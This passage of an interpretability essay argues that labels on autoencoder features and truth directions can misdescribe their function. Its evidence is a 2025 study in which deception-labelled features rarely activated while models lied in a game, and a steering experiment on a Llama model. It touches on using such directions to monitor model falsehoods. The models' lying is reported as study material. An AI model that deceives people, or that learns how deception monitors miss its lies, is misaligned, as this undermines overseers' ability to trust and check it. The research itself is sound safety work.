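A label can correctly describe what activates a feature and still be misleading about what the feature does. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) examined automatically labelled autoencoder features while models lied in a game. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate during most of the lies. Only one feature, labelled as secrecy in interactions, activated reliably.

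The silent features may well respond to text about deception. If so, their labels accurately described the texts that activated them, and the mistake was to infer that a feature for the topic would also be active when the model deceives someone. Researchers could test this by comparing honest and deceptive replies that mention deception with honest and deceptive replies that do not.

Ying and colleagues found another gap between trigger and use. They identified the direction that separated truth from falsehood across all their data sets, then used it to steer a smaller Llama model on 1,024 factual questions. They measured how steering changed the log of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to an incorrect answer's. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average (about a 5 per cent rise in the ratio), but the general direction lowered it by 0.07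 (about a 7 per cent fall).

These effects are small, and the questions tested only factual knowledge, which may have favoured the specific directions. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model says. If so, a monitor could use the general direction to detect falsehoods, but the direction would not make the model more truthful, even though it is labelled "truth".
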